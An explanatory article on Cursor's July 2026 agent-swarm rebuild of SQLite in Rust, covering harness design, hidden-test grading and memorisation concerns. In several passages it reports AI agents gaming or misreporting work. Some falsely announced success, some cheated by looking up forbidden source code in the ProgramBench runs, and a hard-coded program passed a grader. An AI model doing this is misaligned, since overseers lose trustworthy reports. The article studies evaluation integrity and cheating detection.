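# Cursor's July 2026 experiment: rebuilding SQLite in Rust with a swarm of AI agents

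## What Cursor set out to build, and the background needed to follow it

On 20 July 2026 Cursor, a San Francisco company that makes an AI coding assistant, published *Agent swarms and the new model economics* by Wilson Lin. It describes how a large group of AI agents rebuilt SQLite, a very widely used database engine, in the programming language Rust. The agents worked from SQLite's 835-page manual and had no access to the original program, its source code, its tests or the internet. Cursor ran the job with four combinations of AI models and graded each result on millions of database queries with known answers. All four databases eventually answered every query correctly. The cheapest run cost $1,339 and the most expensive $10,565.

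Cursor calls a group of agents like this a swarm. Lin ran the SQLite task on both Cursor's system from early 2026 (the old swarm) and its redesigned successor (the new swarm), and the new swarm did better with every combination of models. Almost everything outsiders know about these runs comes from Lin's report. The one finished codebase Cursor has published, minisqlite, comes from an additional run that the company graded only informally.

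### SQLite, and the path of one query

A database engine stores data in tables and retrieves it on request. Many engines run as separate servers, but SQLite is a library that programmers build into their own software. It keeps a whole database in one ordinary file. This design suits jobs such as storing the contacts on a phone or the bookmarks in a browser. Programs request data in a language called SQL. For example, `SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'Woolf'` requests the titles of books by Woolf.

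That line goes first to the parser, which checks its grammar and breaks it into the column wanted, the table and the condition. The query planner then picks a way to find the rows. If the database has an index on authors, which works like the index of a book, the engine can go straight to the rows for Woolf. Without one, it has to read every row. Both methods give the same titles, but reading every row is far slower on a table of ten million rows. The executor carries out the plan step by step, fetching rows, testing them and returning the titles.

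The executor reads rows from B-trees, which are shallow, branching structures made of fixed-size blocks called pages. It can reach any one of millions of rows by reading a handful of pages. In the example, the engine searches the index's tree for Woolf, finds the row numbers of her books, and looks those numbers up in the tree that holds the table. The file format defines what every byte in those pages means, so one copy of SQLite can open a file that another copy wrote. A rebuild with its own format could answer every query correctly, but it could not open existing SQLite databases.

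The remaining part is the journal and recovery. In its default mode, SQLite copies each original page into a separate file, the journal, before changing it, and restores the old pages after a crash. Even before a SELECT, which changes nothing, the engine has to check whether an earlier program crashed partway through a write. Ordinary queries won't reveal a broken recovery routine, so unlike a broken parser, which shows up on the first query, it can go unnoticed until a laptop's battery dies during a write.

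### What Rust's compiler checks

A compiler translates the text that programmers write into something a computer can run. Rust's compiler refuses to do so unless the text passes an unusually strict set of checks. Each value has to be of the kind that the surrounding code expects, so a piece of text cannot turn up where a row number belongs. Code that handles several possible cases has to handle all of them. The compiler also tracks which part of the program owns each piece of memory, and it rejects most code that could use memory already given up, or change data that another part is reading. (Programmers can switch some of these checks off, in blocks that they have to mark as unsafe.)

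When a check fails, the compiler prints an error message with the file, the line and often a suggested fix. This is close to ideal for an AI agent, which can change the code, run the compiler, read the message and try again without anyone having to write a test first. In January, when his agents were writing a web browser in Rust, Lin said that "you can get a lot of verification just from compilation" (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*).

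The Rust compiler catches many errors, but it doesn't check whether a program handles SQL correctly. If an agent writes a storage routine that skips the last row of every page, the code still compiles as long as the types match, and the database returns wrong answers. When many agents share one program, an agent that changes a widely used function can also break the build for every agent whose code calls it. Lin told Willison that he tolerated this in the browser project because requiring every change to compile would have left agents waiting for one another. He let small errors in, and other changes usually fixed them soon afterwards. He said the errors stayed at a stable rate and did not pile up.

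### Agents, context and shared code

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model working in a loop with tools. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running the compiler, and ordinary software performs it and returns the result to the model as text. The loop repeats until the model marks the task as finished. The software around the models is called the harness. In a swarm, it also assigns the tasks, sets the text each agent starts with and combines the agents' changes. The old and new swarms use different harnesses. Lin gave both the same models, task and time budget, so his main comparison is between the harnesses.

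Models read and write in tokens, units of text that are on average a little shorter than an English word, and their makers charge by the token. The text a model can take into account at once is its context, which has a limit. For Grok 4.5, one of the models in the experiment, the limit is 500,000 tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026). If a page of the SQLite manual holds about 500 words, which is a guess, the manual is about 550,000 tokens long and would exceed that limit before the agent wrote any code. A single agent therefore can't hold the whole job in its context, and Cursor's swarm splits the job between planners, which divide the goal into pieces and write no code, and workers, which each carry out one narrow piece.

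All those workers are editing one program. Programmers who share a codebase use version control, software that keeps a master copy and a history of every change. Each recorded change is called a commit. Suppose two agents copy the parser at the same time. If one edits the top of the file and the other edits the bottom, the software can usually combine their commits automatically. If both rewrite the same line, the result is a merge conflict, and a person or an agent has to choose between the two versions. Merge conflicts are a nuisance for two colleagues, but in the old swarm's attempt at SQLite with Grok 4.5, they came faster and faster until Cursor paused the run.

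### The browser that came before

The old swarm's best-known product was a web browser called FastRender. Lin started it in November 2025 as a side project to see how far single agents could get with something hard, and Cursor took it over as official research once he wanted to try many agents together. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reported in January 2026 that the agents had run for close to a week and written over a million lines of code across 1,000 files. He told Willison that about 2,000 agents were running at once at the peak.

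The agents produced a partly working browser. In the demonstration that Lin gave Willison, it loaded Wikipedia and CNN slowly, but the pages were usable. JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, did not work because an agent had disabled it while its engine was unfinished. The agents also used an existing library for some of the page layout, which conflicts with the idea of building a browser from scratch. Lin attributed this to his own instructions, which had not specified how much the agents should write themselves. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, announced that the browser "kind of works". Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, called systems of this kind buggy and incomplete, and quoted a Cursor engineer who would not yet have switched to the browser from Chrome.

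By July, Lin judged that the browser project had succeeded as a proof of concept but "fell far short of polished software". He had told Willison in January that Cursor didn't intend the browser for real use and had built it to give the harness something large to work on.

The browser project had problems as a way to measure changes to the harness. The agents had copies of the official web standards and could compare screenshots with reference images. But a browser is such a large undertaking that Willison estimated the agents could take many years to run out of new challenges, so a run had no obvious end point. Public test suites for browsers exist, but Lin's January report gives no score on any of them. It gives lines of code, running time and a screenshot, which make it hard to tell whether a change to the harness helped.

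SQLite is far easier to score. Its manual is long but finite, and a query on a given table has a right answer, so Cursor could score the code as a percentage at any point and compare two harnesses hour by hour. Lin's stated reason for choosing SQLite is that the old swarm "had struggled with" it. That makes it a sensible way to test whether known faults are gone, but the gap between the swarms might well be narrower on work that the old one already handled.

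### The models, and Cursor's stake in them

Five models took part in the graded runs. Two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, served only as planners. Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* (2026), and Anthropic introduced Fable 5 in June as more capable than any model it had previously made generally available. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, wrote the code in the runs they planned. Cursor built it from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. In each of the other two runs, a single model did both the planning and the coding. One run used GPT-5.5, which was released on 23 April (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026), and the other used Grok 4.5, a model from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and Cursor that was twelve days old when Lin published.

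These models were strong for their time. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, combines the results of many tests into one Intelligence Index. On 8 July, Fable 5 led that index and Grok 4.5 came fourth, with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 between them. Nine days later, *Four frontier launches in eight days* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) listed Fable 5 still in first place with 60 points, OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol at 59, Opus 4.8 at 56 and Grok 4.5 at 54. Cursor had wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol but used GPT-5.5 instead after trouble with runaway behaviour.

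Composer 2.5 is harder to rank. Artificial Analysis' *Cursor’s Composer 2.5* (2026) placed it third among coding agents in May, with 62 points to the leader's 66 and at a small fraction of the cost. By July Grok 4.5 had 76 points in the same ranking, but Artificial Analysis had replaced one of the component tests, so that score can't be compared with Composer's. Newer models have since overtaken most of the five. They include Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) had ranked by 12 August, and Fable 5.1, available since 1 September according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

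Cursor earns money from two of the five models. Customers can use Composer 2.5 only inside Cursor's products, as Artificial Analysis noted. Lin calls Grok 4.5 "our cost-efficient frontier model", and Cursor trained it jointly with SpaceXAI and includes it in its subscriptions, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*. So three of the four graded combinations ran wholly or partly on models that Cursor sells. The fourth, which used GPT-5.5 in both roles, cost $10,565. Lin concludes that an expensive model is needed only for planning and a cheap one can write the code, which gives readers who agree a reason to buy Composer.

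Cursor itself chose the combinations, ran and graded them, inspected the code for cheating and wrote the report. That does not make the figures wrong, and Composer also had low running costs in outside tests.

Cursor was also being sold at the time. In April 2026 SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, said it had the right either to buy Cursor or to pay it $10 billion to "work together", according to WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). Dina (2026), in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*, reported the binding all-stock agreement on 16 June. Lin's report followed on 20 July, according to Plushcap's *Cursor Blog*, an index of the company's posts. By then the companies had signed a contract and agreed on a price, but the sale had not closed. It took effect on 14 August, according to a regulatory filing cited in Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its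 $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026), and Cursor confirmed it the same day. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes the company as recently acquired. SpaceX's AI division had helped to train one of the models tested in Lin's report.

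## Setting the task and hiding the test

Cursor told the swarm to implement the whole SQLite manual in Rust, without SQLite's source code, its test suites, the compiled program (the binary) or internet access. With the source code, the agents could have translated SQLite from C into Rust piece by piece. With the tests, they could have written code for just the queries being tested. With the binary, an agent unsure how SQLite sorts missing values could have run a query to find out. The internet would have given them all three. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) found that telling agents not to look is a weak substitute for cutting the connection. The benchmark asks a single agent to rebuild an existing program, and SQLite is one of its 200 tasks. In a side experiment, four models had internet access but were forbidden to cheat. A panel of AI judges still flagged cheating in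 20% to 36% of the tasks for the three stronger models, mostly because the agent had looked up the source code.

ProgramBench agents normally get the binary and the documentation, but no internet access. Cursor's agents got only the documentation. To find out how SQLite behaves in an unusual case, they had to read the manual or rely on what the model remembered from training.

Lin doesn't list the manual's 835 pages. SQLite's online documentation includes a page on how its developers test the database, which briefly describes the suite Cursor used for grading. If the manual included that page, the agents could have read about the suite even though nobody told them it existed, but this would have helped them very little without the queries themselves.

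### How sqllogictest grades a database

According to SQLite's *About Sqllogictest*, the sqllogictest suite checks whether a database engine computes the correct answer, but doesn't test speed, transactions and several other things that matter in practice. SQLite's developers wrote it for their own engine, but it works with any engine that accepts SQL.

SQLite's developers use other databases to supply the answers to millions of test queries, which would otherwise have to be worked out by hand. A small program generates the queries by filling templates with random values. In completion mode, Sqllogictest runs the queries on a reference engine such as MySQL and records the results. In validation mode, it runs the same queries on the engine under test and compares the results with those recorded. SQLite's *How SQLite Is Tested* puts the suite at 7.2 million queries and 1.12 gigabytes of test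 data, and lists PostgreSQL, MySQL, Microsoft SQL Server and Oracle as the engines for comparison. Different teams wrote those engines, so when they agree on an answer it is probably right.

A test script is plain text, with blank lines between its records. This invented example uses the real format:

```
statement ok
CREATE TABLE books(title VARCHAR(30), author VARCHAR(30), year INTEGER)

statement ok
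INSERT INTO books VALUES('The Waves', 'Woolf', 1931)

statement ok
INSERT INTO books VALUES('Orlando', 'Woolf', 1928)

query TI rowsort
SELECT title, year FROM books WHERE author = 'Woolf'
----
Orlando
1928
The Waves
1931
```

The three `statement ok` records hold commands that must succeed. (A `statement error` record holds a command that must fail, such as adding a duplicate where the table doesn't allow one.) In the last record, `TI` means the result has two columns, text and then an integer. The expected values follow the dashes, one per line.

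Sqllogictest starts with an empty database, creates the table, adds the two books and runs the query. The engine will probably return *The Waves* first, because it went in first. SQL doesn't guarantee an order unless the query has an `ORDER BY` clause, so either order is correct. The word `rowsort` makes sqllogictest sort the rows as text before comparing them. This puts *Orlando* first, so all four values match and the query passes. An engine with a faulty storage routine that skips the last row of every page would return only *The Waves* and 1931, two of the four values in the script, and the query would fail.

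Sqllogictest has two other sorting modes. `nosort` requires results in exactly the listed order, which suits queries that specify an order. `valuesort` is more lenient because it sorts every value separately and ignores which row it came from. An engine that dated *Orlando* to 1931 and *The Waves* to 1928 would still produce the same four values and pass, whereas `rowsort` would catch the mistake.

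Sqllogictest compares results as printed text, with decimal numbers printed to three places, so 0.33333 and 0.33334 count as the same answer. For long results, a script can store a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from all the values. *Result verification*, from the documentation for another database, DuckDB, shows a line that reads "4 values hashing to" followed by 32 characters. One wrong value changes the hash, and the whole query fails. Scripts can also mark queries for particular engines, because SQL dialects differ. For example, 7/2 is 3.5 in MySQL but 3 in SQLite.

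The grade is the share of the suite's queries that the database answers correctly. If Cursor ran all 7.2 million (Lin says only "millions"), a grade of 80% would mean 5.76 million correct answers. It wouldn't mean that 80% of SQLite works, because every query counts equally and the templates produce queries in large batches. One missing feature can make thousands of queries fail, and one repair can make them all pass.

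*E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives no partial credit, for much the same reason. An agent builds a complete program from a written specification and gets credit only if the program passes every hidden test. Cursor's four graded runs eventually met that stricter standard on sqllogictest.

Ding and colleagues also checked that an agent could work out every tested behaviour from the specification. Cursor used an existing manual and test suite, which might not have matched. But SQLite's documentation is unusually well suited to this, because its requirement matrix numbers individual sentences and links them to tests and code, with sqllogictest as one of the categories. The perfect scores also suggest that the manual was enough to pass every test, at least for models that may already have known SQLite.

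### Why Cursor hid the test, and what it checked afterwards

If agents can see a test, the easiest way to pass it is to store the answers. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, another benchmark for rebuilding whole programs, hides some of its tests so that models can't pass with a lookup table. Even without cheating, agents that can see a score may work on whatever raises it and neglect the parts of the manual that the tests don't cover. Cursor tracked the grade throughout each run but never told the swarm about the test suite.

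Cursor's engineers knew about the hidden test. They had watched the old swarm struggle with this task before they finished the new one, and Lin doesn't say how many practice runs they made or whether earlier scores guided the redesign. Hiding a test from the agents doesn't stop the people who build the harness from tuning it to that test, even unintentionally.

Programs can also pass hidden tests without doing the job. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports 28 defects in the study's own hidden graders. Most of these rejected correct work, but two accepted incorrect work. In one task, the agent was supposed to write a fluid simulator. A 134-line program that simulated nothing evaluated formulas printed in the specification and reported a hard-coded error of zero. It got full marks once the researchers renamed one of its outputs.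 Sqllogictest is less vulnerable to this trick because it compares the rows that queries return and doesn't rely on figures the engine reports about itself, but the case is still a good reason to read the code as well as grade it.

Lin says that after each run, Cursor manually reviewed the code and the run itself for cheating and shortcuts. He says it also confirmed that the agents had built the system evenly, "rather than just in the places where the tests look". He doesn't say who did the reviewing, how long they spent, what counted as a shortcut or how they judged evenness. He doesn't give their findings either, though he implies that nothing disqualified a run.

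The old swarm's run with Grok 4.5 alone produced 68,000 commits in two hours. That is too many to read one by one, so the reviewers must have sampled the commits or used software to search them. For minisqlite, the codebase that Cursor published, Lin reports only an "initial glance" and no deeper manual analysis. At least one run therefore had a lighter check than the phrase "after each run" suggests.

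Other researchers have published their rules. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) reprints the ProgramBench instructions, which forbid finding the existing source code, wrapping the original program or installing the original tool. They also forbid specific steps, such as downloading the project as a dependency and then reading its source in the package manager's cache. Liu and colleagues used software to check whether an agent had installed a forbidden program and to record whether it had reached outside its workspace.

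Cheating is hard to detect even when the rules are written down. In the ProgramBench experiment with internet access, nine AI judges read each record of an agent's work, and they disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks for the three stronger models. Cursor's reviewers had an easier job, because cutting off the internet removes most of the shortcuts available in that experiment. But readers of Lin's report still have to trust the review's result.

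### What the builders' own tests miss

Agents usually write tests for their own code, but a swarm's report of how many pass means little, as a much smaller project shows. In February 2026, Kian Kyars's *Building SQLite with a small swarm* described six agents that spent about three days building an SQLite-like engine in Rust. Two ran on Anthropic's Claude, two on OpenAI's Codex and two on Google's Gemini. They wrote about 19,000 lines of code and 282 tests, and every test passed.

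A reader then tried some one-line queries and found that `select null || 'hello'` returned "NULLhello". In SQL, NULL stands for a missing value and `||` joins two pieces of text. Joining NULL to anything gives NULL, so the query should have returned NULL. Another query, `select null > 5`, crashed the engine.

Kyars later ran sqllogictest on the engine, which passed 64 queries. In one file of more than 1,000 queries, most of the failures came from unsupported features, including subqueries (queries inside other queries) and `CASE`, which chooses between values.

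An agent that has misunderstood NULL will probably write the same misunderstanding into its test, and an agent that never built `CASE` has no reason to test it. Kyars's agents had the real SQLite program to compare against, which Cursor's agents lacked. Running both NULL queries in it could have revealed their errors, but only if one of the agents had thought to do so. Sqllogictest generates queries from templates, regardless of what the builders had in mind.

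The project is less useful for judging how good Cursor's harness is. Kyars used older models on consumer subscriptions, and he called the result a "simulacrum" of SQLite's architecture and an experiment in organising agents.

### What the models may have known already

Lin describes the task as building SQLite "from nothing but its documentation". This is accurate for the files Cursor supplied, but the models' training data very probably included SQLite.

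SQLite's code is in the public domain, and its repository holds the complete source and many of the test scripts. The developers also combine the source files into one large file, which they recommend for building SQLite into a bigger application. Projects that follow this advice and publish their code also publish a copy of SQLite. Other projects have copies of the tests too, including DuckDB, which tests its own database with an extended version of sqllogictest. The manual is on the public web, so the models may have known much of it as well.

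This is a small worry for the tests. A model is unlikely to remember millions of randomly generated queries and their answers, and where a script stores only a hash, remembering it wouldn't help an engine produce the rows. The source code is a more serious worry because it contains details that a manual can leave vague, and a model that remembers it starts with a working design.

Research from the past year shows that models reproduce code from their training data. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) found that code models had memorised licences, documentation, data structures and even unique snippets. The study treats its memorisation rates as minimums because its extraction method misses some of what a model has memorised.

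The swarm wrote Rust and SQLite is written in C, which rules out verbatim copying of SQLite, but a Rust version was public too. *Introducing Limbo*, by Enberg and Costa, announced a complete rewrite of SQLite in Rust. Willison (2024) linked to it on 10 December, quoting its goal of being "fully compatible at the language and file format level". The rewrite had been public for about nineteen months when Lin's report came out.

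Yang and colleagues tested whether models were relying on recall by requiring them to rebuild each program in a different language from the original. If the models had relied on remembered text, their scores should have fallen. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did noticeably worse, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2%. The researchers suspect that the rule pushed some models towards a language they handle better, which makes the results hard to interpret as a measure of memory.

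The swarm's code also looks very different from SQLite's. The new swarm's hybrid runs produced engines of under 10,000 lines, while SQLite has about 156,000, so they can't be line-by-line translations. But a model can reproduce how code from its training works without reproducing the text. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on particular functions with earlier versions from before that training. Each model completed a function from its opening, and the researchers ran the completed version and the original on the same inputs. For 0.3% to 3.4% of the functions, only the model with the extra training reproduced the behaviour, and the text of its code looked different from the original. Comparing the text alone missed more than 90% of the functions flagged by running the code.

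Those percentages are small, and they come from open models that complete one function at a time. SQLite's code is more likely to be memorised than an average function, since Meeus and colleagues found memorisation more often where training data held many similar versions of the same code. Even so, remembering a few functions is not enough to produce a whole database.

The best reply is that the old swarm used the same models and did worse. Grok 4.5 had the same memory of SQLite under both harnesses, so memory alone can't explain the gap. At most, the new harness may have helped the models use what they knew. The objection therefore does little to weaken Cursor's main comparison. But the reply doesn't support the claim about documentation, because both swarms could have relied on the same memories.

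Having memorised a program is also not enough to rebuild it. None of the nine models in ProgramBench fully rebuilt SQLite or any other program, even with the original binary to consult, although these were single agents using older models, mostly on small budgets. Epoch AI screened the MirrorCode programs for signs that models had memorised them. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, but Epoch AI can't rule out that memorisation helps.

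So the agents probably did construct the databases, with help from what their models had learned about SQLite in training. How much this helped is unknown. It matters to anyone who wants a swarm to build a private system from a specification, because no model will have been trained on that system's code. The specification will have to include the kind of information that the agents could recall about SQLite.

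### How to separate recall from construction

Cursor could start with the records it already has of the agents' work. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) includes instructions for an AI judge that reads such a record and flags any statement that the agent is recalling the original code. Running a judge like this on the SQLite records would be cheap, but it would miss any recall that the agents didn't put into words.

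A run without the manual would be a better test of how much the manual helped. The same swarm, with the same models and time, would be told to write SQLite in Rust with nothing to read. The further its score fell below the original, the more the 835-page manual had contributed to the grade. At the price of Cursor's cheapest graded run, this would cost about $1,300.

Researchers can also disguise the task. Liu and colleagues deleted the central module of a scientific software package and asked models to rebuild it. One version, by the model Sonnet 5, scored 0.96 for similarity to the original, where 1 means identical, and repeated its internal variable names. The researchers then renamed everything and removed references to the published paper. The models' similarity scores fell from a range of 0.51–0.96 to 0.03–0.44, but no model passed less often. This suggests, on thin evidence from only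 eleven runs, that the models had been using their memory of the original without needing it. Liu and colleagues also tried software newer than the models' training data, and Fable 5.1 passed eight of nine runs.

Changing SQLite's behaviour would hide it better than renaming it, since any model would recognise a SQL database under a new name. Cursor could edit the manual so that missing values sort last instead of first, 7/2 gives 3.5 instead of 3, and a few dozen other rules differ from the real ones. It would make the same changes in a private copy of SQLite, then run the existing queries through that copy in sqllogictest's completion mode, which would fill in the new answers.

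The database could give the new answers to the changed queries only if the swarm had read the manual. SQLite's usual answers would suggest that the swarm had worked from memory, though an agent that can build from a manual might still slip into SQLite's familiar rules out of habit. The run without a manual would help interpret this result by showing how much of SQLite the swarm can produce from memory.

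## Dividing the work, reviewing it and sharing what was learned

Cursor's browser project began with a single agent. Lin asked Opus 4.5 for a detailed plan of a browser engine and then kept telling it to continue. He recalls in *Towards self-driving codebases* (February 2026) that the agent wrote good code in small pieces but lost track of the project, and often stopped and announced success with most of the work undone. He then had it map out the major tasks and started an agent for each one by hand. More work got done, but the results were little better, because the agents could not talk to one another or comment on the project as a whole.

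### From equal agents to planners and workers

Lin's first real swarm had no hierarchy. He thought a plan made in advance would be too rigid for a project whose path nobody could foresee, so he gave every agent the same role and a shared file listing what the others were doing. An agent claimed a task by writing in the file. To keep two agents from claiming the same task, the harness used a lock, and only the agent holding it was supposed to change the file.

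The agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, tried to take it when they already had it, and sometimes changed the file without it. Even when the lock worked, the other agents had to wait while one held it. Lin wrote in January that twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three.

He then removed the lock. Any agent could read the file at any time, and an agent's change failed only if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was sturdier, but no agent was responsible for the whole project, so they all picked small, safe changes and still left the hard tasks undone. The work went on for long periods without progress.

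Next, Lin separated the roles. A planner wrote out the approach, an executor was responsible for carrying it out, workers did the individual tasks, and a judge decided after each round whether to run another. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round took as long as its slowest worker, and a mistaken plan could not be corrected until the next round. So Lin let the executor plan as it worked, and he dropped the judge because agents had become reasonably good at finishing what they started. The executor now had to plan, explore the code, start tasks, check on workers, review and merge their changes, and decide when the project was done. It paused at random, wrote code itself, would not assign more than a few tasks, and declared the job complete too early.

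Lin's answer was to let planners start further planners, each with its own part of the project, and to keep all of them away from the coding. (The January post still has a judge alongside these sub-planners, so the stages may have overlapped.)

The early versions also had an integrator, an agent that checked quality and merged the workers' changes. Changes from hundreds of workers queued up for this one agent, so Lin removed it. Lin also wrote in his January post that workers could already handle conflicts themselves. By July he had decided that they were bad at it, and in the new swarm a neutral agent handles conflicts instead.

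### How a goal becomes one worker's task

Both swarms use a tree of tasks, with planners and workers. Lin's July report briefly describes the two roles, and his February post explains how work passes between them in the old swarm.

A root planner receives the user's instructions, looks at the current state of the code and issues specific tasks. It isn't told which agents pick them up. When part of the project is large enough to divide again, the planner starts a sub-planner, which owns that part completely and can start sub-planners of its own. A worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and doesn't communicate with other agents. When it finishes, it writes a single handoff, which the harness delivers to the planner that requested the task. The handoff covers what the worker did, where it departed from the instructions, and any findings or concerns. The planner then fetches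 the latest code and can issue more tasks, even if it had considered its part finished.

Willison saw a live tree of this kind in January, in a browser run that had been going for almost 46 hours. It had nine planners, with 111 tasks in progress and 232 finished. The whole tree was working on CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. One planner handled custom properties and another handled stylesheet parsing. Lin had split the browser into several streams of work, each with its own machine and tree, and each machine ran about 300 agents.

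Prompt wording affected how finely planners divided the work. They produced only a few tasks when asked to "generate many tasks", but their plans were much more ambitious when Lin asked for 20 to 100.

For SQLite, a tree might look like the one below. This is an illustration and doesn't come from any of Cursor's runs.

```
Implement the SQLite manual in Rust
├─ Parser
├─ Query planner
├─ Executor
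│  ├─ Joins and sorting
│  ├─ Built-in functions
│  └─ Expressions
│     ├─ Comparisons and NULL
│     ├─ Text matching
│     └─ CASE              (one worker's task)
├─ Tables, indexes and file format
└─ Transactions and recovery
```

The root planner reads enough of the manual to choose the five main components. It also makes decisions that affect all of them, such as how the program represents a value that may be a number, text or NULL. The planner for the executor finds that expressions (formulas such as `year + 1`) are a large subject and starts a sub-planner for them. That sub-planner writes the task for `CASE`, the feature that Kyars's small swarm never built. The task might tell the worker to support both forms of `CASE`, stop at the first condition that holds, and return NULL if no condition holds and there is no `ELSE`. It might also tell the worker to use the existing comparison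 function instead of writing another.

The worker may need four pages of the manual, plus the surrounding code. Those pages come to about 2,600 tokens, based on the earlier guess of 550,000 for all 835 pages. The worker can ignore the journal and the file format. Suppose it finds during testing that the comparison function treats the number 1 and the text '1' as equal, which SQLite doesn't do when it compares the two directly. The worker finishes `CASE` and reports the problem in its handoff, and the sub-planner issues a new task to fix the function.

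A tree like this can also divide a project in the wrong place. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) describes a team of agents that rebuilt the interpreter for Lua, a programming language. The main agent wrote the core and gave each of the nine standard libraries to a different agent. Two of those libraries need information from the core about which functions are running, but no agent had the job of building that connection. An agent working alone passed 76 tests that the team failed, and 69 of them depended on the missing connection. In Cursor's new swarm, planners can't leave design decisions to the agents below them. This should help, as long as the planner notices that there is a decision to make.

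### Smaller contexts or more hands

Lin thinks the tree works mainly because it keeps each agent's context small. An agent doing a whole project alone has to remember the overall goal, its current position and the details of the code it is working on. Concentrating on either the goal or the details makes it handle the other worse. In the swarm, planners never see the low-level detail, and workers can use their whole context for one narrow piece. Lin suspects that this matters more than having many agents working at once, and that it helps even on moderately sized tasks.

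Cursor's own history fits this explanation. The single agent lost track of the browser, and so did the executor that had too many jobs. But Lin changed several things at each step, and he used older models. The July experiment doesn't test the explanation, because both swarms had the tree. Its "solo" runs also had many agents, all using the same model.

The experiment lacks a comparison with a single agent that has the same model, manual and spending limit as the swarm and can summarise its context whenever it fills up. That agent would need more hours, since it can't spend the money as fast as hundreds of agents can. A second useful run would keep the tree but allow only one worker at a time. If small contexts explain the gain, this run should reach the same score with about the same number of tokens, but take much longer.

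Lyu and colleagues compared single agents with teams on other projects. They drew 30 tasks at random from ProgramBench and 30 from NL2Repo, a benchmark in which agents build Python libraries from written specifications. An agent either worked alone or could delegate to subagents, in which case it typically started seven to ten. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed from 76.2% to 77.4% on ProgramBench and from 67.7% to 70.6% on NL2Repo, for more than three times the cost. Two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about seven points on average, so a gain of this size on a single task could be due to chance. At equal cost, the single agent did as well as the team or better.

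Teams helped more on the hard ProgramBench tasks, where with GPT-5.6 Sol they scored 8.8 points higher on average than a single agent. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, the gain was only 2.8 points, because the single agent had become better at checking its own work before stopping.

The same researchers also tested the effect of clearing an agent's context. They took three hard tasks on which a single agent had worked for 8 to 12 hours and slowed down. One run continued the old conversation, while another cleared it every three hours and carried on from the code. Across two models, the runs with cleared conversations were ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons, but finished clearly ahead in only one. A new team starting from the same code improved the score sooner than the single agent with a cleared conversation, but did not improve it more for the same money.

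This is decent evidence for part of Lin's explanation. An empty context gets a stalled agent moving again, and a team adds little beyond that per dollar, so some of the benefit may be available without a swarm. On one task, though, an older model's single agent stayed behind the team even with fresh sessions. It had written all 7,728 lines in one file, while the team had spread its code across 22 files. The main agents in these teams also wrote code, so their contexts filled with the detail that Cursor's planners avoid, and none of the teams had anywhere near hundreds of agents. The results strengthen the case for the single-agent run on SQLite, but they can't replace it.

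### Deciding when a piece is good enough

Dividing the work creates another problem, because agents build on one another's results, including the bad ones. In *AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026), each task specifies the agent responsible, the result it should deliver and the conditions for accepting that result. A supervising agent checks the result against those conditions and sends it back with comments if it falls short. Tasks that depend on the result can't start until the supervisor has accepted it, but unrelated tasks can go ahead.

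Li and colleagues tested this on 117 crafting puzzles from a simulation of the game Minecraft. AutoSwarm solved 74.4% of them, and a single agent with the same model solved 60.7%. Two other kinds of team, each with a coordinator but without AutoSwarm's rules, solved 48.7% and 52.1%. When the researchers switched off the supervisors' review, AutoSwarm solved 61.5%, only slightly more than the single agent. When they removed the written acceptance conditions instead, it solved 70.1%. They ran each version only once, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

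On 20 long programming tasks, AutoSwarm raised the pass rate by 10 to 15 points with three different models, which is only two or three extra tasks. One task involved a buffer pool, the part of a database that keeps pages in memory. A single agent wrote most of it but left an empty stub for the component that decides which page to discard. AutoSwarm gave that component to a separate agent, which built it.

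Cursor had removed its integrator because it was a single gate that held up hundreds of workers. AutoSwarm has a gate for each supervisor, which at least spreads out the waiting. The puzzles are too small to show whether that would be fast enough for a swarm of Cursor's size.

### Reviewing the same work in different ways

Lin writes that in a long run with many agents, later work builds on small mistakes unless something catches them. Cursor therefore tried several kinds of reviewer, which he calls lenses. Some saw the worker's full transcript, the record of everything it had read, written and run. Others saw only the worker's output or only the codebase. Cursor also tried reviewers that ran on different models.

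In the `CASE` example, a reviewer with the transcript could see that the worker had guessed a rule about NULL without opening the right page, but it would also read the worker's reasons for the guess and might find them convincing. A reviewer with only the output has to judge the code without those reasons. A reviewer that looks at the whole codebase might notice that two components compare values differently, even though each looks fine by itself.

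Lin argues for using several lenses because no single one catches everything, but lenses with different weaknesses "stack". Suppose a swarm makes 1,000 mistakes and each of three reviewers catches 60% of them. If the reviewers' misses are independent, the first misses 400, the second misses 160 of those, and the third misses 64 of those, so together they catch 93.6%.

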